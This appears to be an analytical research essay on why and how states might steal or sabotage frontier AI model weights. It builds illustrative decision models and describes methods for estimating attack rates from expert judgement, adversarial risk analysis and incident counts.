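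Better security could raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, but many of the same protections are needed against theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack.

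### Reasons to hold back

A state with nuclear weapons can tolerate a rival's lead as long as it could still strike back after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed with Rodriguez whether AI could take that ability away, for example by finding all of an adversary's weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts it and argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to risk war by sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. It might still steal the rival's models, since theft is less provocative and easier to hide.

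A state that attacks can also lose access it spent years gaining. Suppose access to a developer is worth $3 billion and has a 90% chance of lasting another year if unused. Theft halves that chance, while sabotage reduces it to zero. With next year's gains discounted by a tenth, theft costs the state about $1.2 billion in lost access and sabotage about $2.4 billion. But if the state expected the next model to be decisive, it would have no reason to save its access for a later one.

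Rivals could also try to reassure each other. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States make its AI industry hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. Yet Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes, so each side would probably keep spying on the other's developers even under mutual restraint. A developer that found an intruder might not be able to tell whether the intruder wanted its weights or information about its progress.

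Patell and Guest list what a rival would have to believe before it feared for its survival: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get there, and that it would use the advantage against the rival. If the rival put these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones came true, it would see a 10% chance of all three happening. Reassurance that halved the last figure would lower that chance to 5%.

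Such reassurance is hard to give. Patell and Guest point out that a promise that requires enough sacrifice to be believed today could look trivial beside the gains from dominance, and that a later government might want different things. Reassurance would also do more to prevent sabotage than theft, because a state that trusted the United States not to attack it would still find the model useful.

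### Do China's leaders believe in decisive AI?

A state's effort grows with the value its leaders perceive. Clark (2025), discussing RAND's study of preventive attack in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, writes that the danger of such an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma in this, because explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make them more willing to attack.

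Much of the public evidence suggests that China's leaders care more about adopting AI widely than about reaching AGI first. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone of the new five-year plan on AI "remarkably subdued". In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke says the government's AI Plus document does not mention AGI, but adds that the omission doesn't mean the government fails to understand AGI's importance. Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, contrasts an American quest for "the singularity" with a practical Chinese path. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race misleading, and American Affairs suggests that the preference for adoption may be a sincere judgement about where AI's benefits lie. Mazarr adds that, in most reports, Chinese experts do not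 see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

Other observers think China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI had become an explicit goal by 2025, with frontier research and wide adoption supporting each other. It quotes Xi Jinping urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 it was safe to read it that way. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* considers that reading unsafe now, because the new five-year plan distinguishes the term from general-purpose large models. A later article in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese laboratories aren't focused on the frontier, citing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

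The two readings of the five-year plan are compatible, since AGI can be a separate goal in a plan that says little about it. Laboratories' ambitions are also weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks. Governments use public plans to direct companies and local officials, and one that meant to steal a decisive model would be unlikely to announce it. China's leaders might decide that AGI is worth trying to steal long before they are willing to fund a race to build it, as Soviet leaders did with the atomic bomb. China's emphasis on adoption is therefore better evidence against an all-out race than against theft.

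What American officials say could change how highly China ranks frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's aim of "global AI dominance". In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* describes the American view of AI as often "abstract and hyperbolic". Talk of dominance gives Chinese leaders reason to think that the United States is seeking a decisive advantage and would use it, whether or not such an advantage is technically possible.

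Statements by companies may have the same effect. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if people come to believe there is a race. They also note that Washington has loosened export controls on advanced chips, which contradicts the talk of a race. No public evidence shows that an American speech has changed a Chinese spy agency's targets.

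### Comparing theft, sabotage and waiting

Let L be the loss a state expects if it waits and lets the rival keep its lead. An attempt at theft or sabotage avoids a share f of that loss on average, allowing for failures, and has a cost c, which includes lost access and retaliation. Its gain compared with waiting is

fL − c

In this illustration, theft carries a penalty of 1 unit and sabotage a penalty of 50, mainly because sabotage is more likely to bring retaliation. Sabotage prevents 30% of the loss at every stage. Theft succeeds 40% of the time, but a stolen model closes less of the gap as the rival pulls ahead.

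| Illustrative lead | Loss from waiting (L) | Share avoided by theft | Gain from theft | Gain from sabotage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 2 | 40% | −0.2 | −49.4 | Wait |
| A few months | 10 | 40% | 3 | −47 | Theft |
| One year | 100 | 30% | 29 | −20 | Theft |
| Two years | 300 | 20% | 59 | 40 | Theft |
| Decisive | 1,000 | 10% | 99 | 250 | Sabotage |

With subscripts for sabotage (s) and theft (t), sabotage is better than theft when

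(fₛ − fₜ)L > cₛ − cₜ

The answer depends above all on how useful a stolen model remains. If a stolen model let the state catch up fully even in the last row, theft would avoid 40% of the loss and gain 399. Sabotage would then be the worse choice however large the lead became, because it costs more and avoids less of the loss. If sabotage avoids more of the loss than theft, its cost determines how large the lead must be before the state switches from theft to sabotage. Adding a 2% chance of a war that would cost 10,000 units lowers the gain from sabotage in the last row to 50, which makes theft the better choice again.

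Leaders' doubts about whether a model would give a decisive lead deter sabotage more than theft. If they ignore any smaller benefit, theft is worth trying once they put the probability of the decisive lead in the last row above 1%, but sabotage is better only above about 25%. Leaders who considered decisive AI possible but unlikely would therefore refrain from sabotage and still try to steal the model. They would wait only if they were almost certain that it would not give a decisive lead, or if theft became much more dangerous.

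Defences can change the choice too. If better security cut the chance of a successful theft from 40% to 4%, a state facing a two-year lead would gain 5 from theft but 40 from sabotage. Protecting only the weights could therefore divert the state to sabotage. If data centres were also dispersed, so that sabotage avoided 10% of the loss from the lead instead of 30%, the state would lose 20 from sabotage. Theft would again be the better choice, though the state would gain only 5 from it.

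The table lists the options separately, but a state could copy a model first and sabotage the project later, perhaps using the same access. Waiting to sabotage the project would also give the state time to learn whether the rival's lead is decisive. That time would be very useful if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, but of little use if the rival could get far ahead within weeks.

### Which signs would distinguish them?

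If states were making an unprecedented effort to steal AI models, we would expect them to reassign skilled teams that now target ministries and arms makers. Intrusions against those targets should fall, while attempts against AI developers and their suppliers should rise.

A turn to sabotage should show in what intruders do once inside. Break-ins at data centres, power suppliers or chip makers that took nothing useful for running a model would be some evidence of it, especially if they increased after a developer improved the protection of its weights. Official warnings that threatened retaliation over automated AI research would also support the deterrence account, since a threat can deter only those who know about it.

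Restraint is harder to confirm than theft or sabotage. A developer might find an intruder who had had access for years and never copied the weights, but the intruder could have been waiting for a better model. A fall in detected attempts could mean only that attackers had become better at hiding. Formal commitments between governments would be useful evidence of restraint only if intrusions also declined at targets that were good at detecting them.

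Changes in how China treats its own models could show what its leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* mentions reports that China may restrict access to its open models, but whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how is unclear. A government that began guarding its best models as military secrets would probably also value a rival's more highly.

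## How can the parameters be estimated from weak evidence?

Nobody outside the intelligence services has a data series on attempted thefts of frontier weights from which to estimate the parameters. Analysts must rely on rough ranges, the judgement of experts on state espionage, and a few incident counts. This evidence can rule out some values and show which parameter is most worth learning more about, though it can't determine any parameter exactly.

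### A procedure with ranges

The analyst first needs a proxy for V, the model's value to the attacker. A model's lead in months over the best open-weight model is a good choice because several groups publish estimates of it and it is close to what a thief gains. The attack rate depends on the ratio V/V₀, so a measure that always understates the lead by half still gives the right ratio. Switching measures midway would distort it, since a move between Epoch AI's two tests would look like a 50% rise in value. The analyst also needs a rough estimate of how much the value of a month's lead has grown, since models can become more useful while the gap stays the same.

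The analyst next estimates the starting attack rate, λ₀. If a leading cyber power runs 100 standard operations a year and directs between one in 1,000 and one in 50 of them at the developer, λ₀ is between 0.1 and 2 a year. The analyst then sets ranges for the elasticity ε, the ceiling on attempts and the success probability p, and changes one quantity at a time while keeping the others at their best guesses.

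The table does this for a tenfold rise in value, using constant elasticity up to the ceiling. When every quantity is set to its best guess, the yearly chance of theft is 7.6%.

| Illustrative quantity | Best guess | Range | Yearly chance of theft across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, attempts a year | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2 | 1.6% to 22% |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2.5% to 22% |
| Ceiling, attempts a year | 5 | 1 to 20 | 4.9% to 7.6% |
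| Success probability | 5% | 1% to 20% | 1.6% to 27% |

The success probability, p, affects the result most, and the ceiling affects it least. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on estimating p, perhaps by studying how professional testers fare against similar defences, before trying to count a state's teams.

But changing one quantity at a time can hide how much that quantity matters. Raising the ceiling from 5 to 20 makes no difference in the table because the other best guesses keep the attack rate below 5. If value rose a hundredfold and ε were 1, the yearly chance of theft would be 22% with a ceiling of 5 and 63% with a ceiling of 20.

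Using only best guesses also underestimates the average chance of theft. Suppose ε is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and p is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%. Over the nine combinations, the average chance after a tenfold rise in value is 15%, twice the figure from the best guesses. If a high ε always came with a high p, as it might for a state that tries harder in every way, the average would be 24%. With more quantities, a computer can draw thousands of random combinations and average the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

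### Working out what the attacker would choose

Adversarial risk analysis derives the chance of an attack from the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) uses a very simple version. The attacker attacks if the chance of success it sees, p, is higher than its break-even point, b, the lowest chance at which it would act. For a state weighing a single theft, b is the cost of the attempt, including the expected cost of exposure, divided by V.

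The analyst knows neither p nor b. If the analyst's uncertainty about the difference between them follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

Chance of attack = Φ((p − b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose an analyst's best guesses are that the state believes it has a 10% chance of success and needs 15% to break even, with a σ of 5 percentage points. The chance of attack is then Φ(−1), or 16%. If V doubles, the break-even point halves to 7.5% and the chance of attack rises to 69%. For a less certain analyst, with a σ of 10 points, it rises only from 31% to 60%. Near the break-even point, this method gives an elasticity of about 2 for the first analyst and 1 for the second, so the estimate depends partly on how much the analyst knows.

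A 16% chance of attack may reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the state's fixed aims, rather than the share of reviews at which the state will attack. In that case, the state may attack at every review or at none. With four reviews a year, an expected rate of 0.63 attempts a year could mean a 16% chance of four attempts and an 84% chance of none. This method can therefore produce a smooth curve even if the state responds in a single step.

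The fuller method gives the attacker several options. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) studied a document-management company with 60 staff whose competitor might flood its website with traffic. They drew a possible attacker at random, with its own beliefs about the gains and the risk of detection, and worked out how many attacks, from 0 to 30, would suit it best. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each number of attacks. For the company's risk of fire, they instead used five years of fire brigade records, which gave about 2% a year. Past frequencies work for fires because having more valuable contents doesn't make a building a target for fire.

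Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate three kinds of uncertainty. For theft, these are uncertainty about whether a given attempt succeeds, about what the state believes and wants, and about how it reaches its decisions. They call the last kind "concept uncertainty". A state might compare expected gains, as the formula assumes, or its officials might work through a list of priorities. An analyst could not determine which from more data on what models are worth.

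Gomez and colleagues ran a small test of the method in April 2019, asking 96 people in Spain for three forecasts, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated the decision-maker's break-even point and chance of success. About 30% of the direct answers contradicted the estimates that followed. Forecasts that assumed people always act when the odds favour it were worse than the direct answers, but three formulas that allowed for uncertainty gave better forecasts.

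Even with those formulas, about half of the forecasts scored worse than answering 50% to every question would have. Some of the improvement came from moving poorly informed forecasts towards 50%, which would be a serious mistake for a rare event such as a top-priority operation against one company. The participants were also judging celebrities and politicians, about whom they knew far more than outsiders know about an intelligence service. The experiment supports asking about aims and odds separately, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

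Staff recruitment needs an extra step because the state and the employee each have a decision to make, so the analyst needs a break-even point for each. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders by treating the insider as the attacker.

### Asking experts in a structured way

An analyst can also ask experts to estimate the parameters. Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at SaferAI, did this for their 2025 models of cyberattacks that use AI. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they rely on experts because historical data are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts the work among the field's few foundational publications.

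The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, in this case two benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
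6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers in a session led by experienced forecasters and then answered again. They covered only one scenario, which required 50 such estimates from each expert.

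The chance of success, p, is the product of the chances at each stage of an attack, so it is very sensitive to small errors in those estimates. If an attack has ten stages, an 80% chance at each gives an 11% chance overall, while 70% gives less than 3%.

The starting figures for attack frequency come from published incidents, police and government reports, and case studies, which an expert then reviewed. Murray and colleagues warn that attackers rarely reveal their failures and that victims can report only what they notice. If victims notice half of all attempts and publish a quarter of those, the published count is an eighth of the true count. In some of the models, failures during early preparation lower the attack frequency λ instead of counting as failed attacks, so this λ can't be consistently combined with a p from a source that counts such failures as attempts.

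Estimating the theft of AI models needs a different structure, because the SaferAI models describe what attackers can do with AI but not how much they want to steal it. The developer's lead over open-weight models should replace the benchmarks in the fourth step. When only a few states matter, it would be better to estimate each state's attempts separately, with a ceiling based on its teams, than to multiply an average by the number of states. Murray and colleagues also hold defences constant, but a developer's defences may change whether a state attacks or gives up.

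Another problem, which Murray and colleagues point out, is that the numbers of attackers and attempts start at zero for a kind of attack that does not yet occur, so estimating how many times larger they will become is useless. Theft of frontier weights is close to this case because it has no confirmed example, so experts would have to estimate the number of attempts directly. They might be asked how many operations costing $10 million or more a named state would begin next year against a developer whose best unreleased model was four months ahead of open-weight models. Repeating the question with leads of eight and twelve months would give each expert's implied elasticity.

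Experts should also estimate the yearly chance of theft directly. If an expert's answers on the separate quantities imply 15% but the direct estimate is 3%, the expert may have allowed for something missing from the model, such as the developer's reaction to a failed attempt. Comparing the two can also improve the direct estimate. Most participants in the Spanish experiment kept their first forecast after thinking about aims and odds, but those who changed it became more accurate on average.

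Language models can answer thousands of such questions for little money, but they seem least reliable on attack rates. When Murray and colleagues compared experts simulated by language models with human experts, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70%, and nobody knows whether the humans were more accurate.

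### Updating on a count of incidents

Incident counts can then shift the odds between two explanations. Suppose a developer expects to detect 4 serious attempts in a year if targeting is flat and 8 if it is rising, and considers both equally likely beforehand. It then detects 7. Under Bayes' rule, the odds change by the ratio of the chances that each explanation gave to that count. For random, independent attempts, the ratio is

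(8/4)⁷ × exp(−(8 − 4)) = 2.34

Even odds therefore become 2.34 to 1, or a 70% chance that targeting is rising. If the developer had started at 20%, it would have ended at 37%. Starting from even odds, a count of 5 would have lowered the probability to 37%, and a count of 10 would have raised it to 95%.

Seven attempts may also come from only a few campaigns. If every campaign produced two attempts, the evidence would be about half as strong and would raise a 50% probability only to about 60%.

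Better detection could undo the inference. Suppose it alone would raise the flat prediction from 4 detected attempts to 7. A developer comparing that explanation with rising targeting and unchanged detection would then give rising targeting a probability of 48%, almost where it started. Detection and targeting could also both have increased, in which case we would expect 14 detected attempts.

| Illustrative explanation | Expected detected attempts | Chance of detecting exactly 7 |
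|---|---|---|
| Flat targeting, same detection | 4 | 6.0% |
| Flat targeting, better detection | 7 | 14.9% |
| Rising targeting, same detection | 8 | 14.0% |
| Rising targeting, better detection | 14 | 1.7% |

If all four explanations were equally likely beforehand, a count of 7 would leave a 43% chance that targeting is rising. If the developer knew its detection had improved this much, the chance would fall to about 10%, because rising targeting should then have produced many more than 7 detections.

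A developer can measure its detection rate by staging mock attacks, then estimate the number of real attempts by dividing the attempts it detected by that rate. If its defenders caught 40% of mock attacks last year and 70% this year, 4 detected attempts last year and 7 this year would both imply about 10 real ones. This estimate works only if the mock attacks are as hard to notice as real ones, which is doubtful for operations by the most capable states.

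A developer can also use counts of attempts to update its estimate of the attack rate. Suppose its initial belief in a rate of 0.5 a year carries the same weight as having seen one attempt in two years. If it then records three attempts in a year and misses none, its new estimate is four attempts in three years, or 1.3 a year. If the initial belief carried the weight of ten attempts in 20 years, the new estimate would be 13 attempts in 21 years, or 0.62 a year. An analyst who thinks the rate is changing should therefore give old evidence little weight.

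The lack of any confirmed theft sets a weak upper limit on the rate of successful theft. If every theft became public and developers averaged more than 0.2 thefts a year each, the chance of seeing none across five developers in three years would be less than 5%. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the limit rises to two per developer a year, which rules out very little.

### Other reasons for a rising count

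A count of incidents can also rise for reasons other than better detection. There may be more AI developers to attack, and each may have more staff to deceive or recruit. Attacks may become cheaper, and companies may become more willing to report them. If each of these four changes raised the count by 20%, together they would more than double it, an increase as large as the difference between flat and rising targeting in the example.

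Some of these confounders are easy to correct for. An analyst can follow the same developers from year to year and count approaches to employees per thousand staff. Counting only incidents that companies had to disclose under an unchanged rule helps correct for changes in willingness to report. The effect of cheaper attacks is harder to separate without comparing AI developers with other targets.

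The right corrections depend on the purpose of the estimate. A developer deciding how much security to buy should include any increase caused by cheaper attacks, because those attacks are real. An analyst estimating how strongly states respond to value should exclude that increase. Neither should count an increase that comes only from more reporting.

### How good are AI 2027's numbers?

In the security supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean gives some of the few published figures for theft from frontier developers. The best known, described earlier, is the doubling in the share of well-placed staff at a leading American developer who leak secrets to China. The table gives the head counts behind it.

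| Date in the forecast | Staff with access | Leaking to China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The number of leakers quadruples by December 2026, but the number of staff doubles, so the share of staff who leak only doubles. Someone who counted only leakers would overestimate how much harder China was trying.

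Even if the Manhattan Project were a fair basis for the starting figure, five cases in 1,000 could reflect an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, a range that includes the whole forecast rise to 1%. And some of the most important atomic spies volunteered, so their number is a poor guide to how many AI researchers a Chinese service could recruit today.

A poll that Dean cites gives a partial check on Dean's figure of one leaker among 200 carefully chosen staff, or 0.5%. In an online session in January 2025, ten people estimated the chance that a government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after selection to avoid this. For an American project, the answer was 51%. If each researcher were equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, that would imply a rate of about 0.36%. A rate of 1% would have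 given 87%. The poll therefore fits Dean's figure fairly well, though ten answers can't support much precision. These figures count people already leaking, not attempts to recruit them, so none of them is an attack rate.

In Dean's scenario, China steals model weights in early 2027, but this happens in a single storyline, the "racing" branch, and Dean gives no probability for that date. An analyst shouldn't model it as a 100% chance of theft in 2027, and the lack of a known theft by then wouldn't by itself show that the underlying estimates were wrong.

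The larger poll was taken at an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Participants considered the statement that a state would "most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company" before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed. The 78% agreement is the share of respondents who agreed, not an estimate of the probability of theft, since someone who thought the chance was 55% could have agreed, and so could someone who was certain.

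Even a random sample of 27 would leave the true level of agreement somewhere between about 59% and 89%. This sample was not random. The respondents attended a workshop on AI security, so they are probably more worried about theft than other security professionals, and they may also know more about it.

The poll implies a lower attack rate than the headline suggests. If "most likely" means a 50% chance over the roughly five years to the end of 2029, and the risk is constant and spread evenly over five American developers, each faces a yearly chance of about 2.7%, close to the 2.5% in the worked case with one attempt every two years. If the risk rises over time, the yearly chance would be lower at first and higher later.

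By December 2026, about two of those five years had passed without a publicly confirmed theft. If every theft became public immediately, a respondent who began at 50% and expected a constant risk should now put the chance of a theft before 2030 at about 34%. But the ten people in the January 2025 session put the chance that the American government would learn within a month of a theft in 2027 at only 46.9%, and the government might not announce it, so the answer should fall by less. A respondent who expected most of the risk late in the decade would have even less reason to revise it.

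Both polls predate the 2026 models whose cyber abilities rose sharply. Asking a larger group the same questions would show whether opinion has shifted, and asking for a probability for each year would make the answers much easier to use in a quantitative model.
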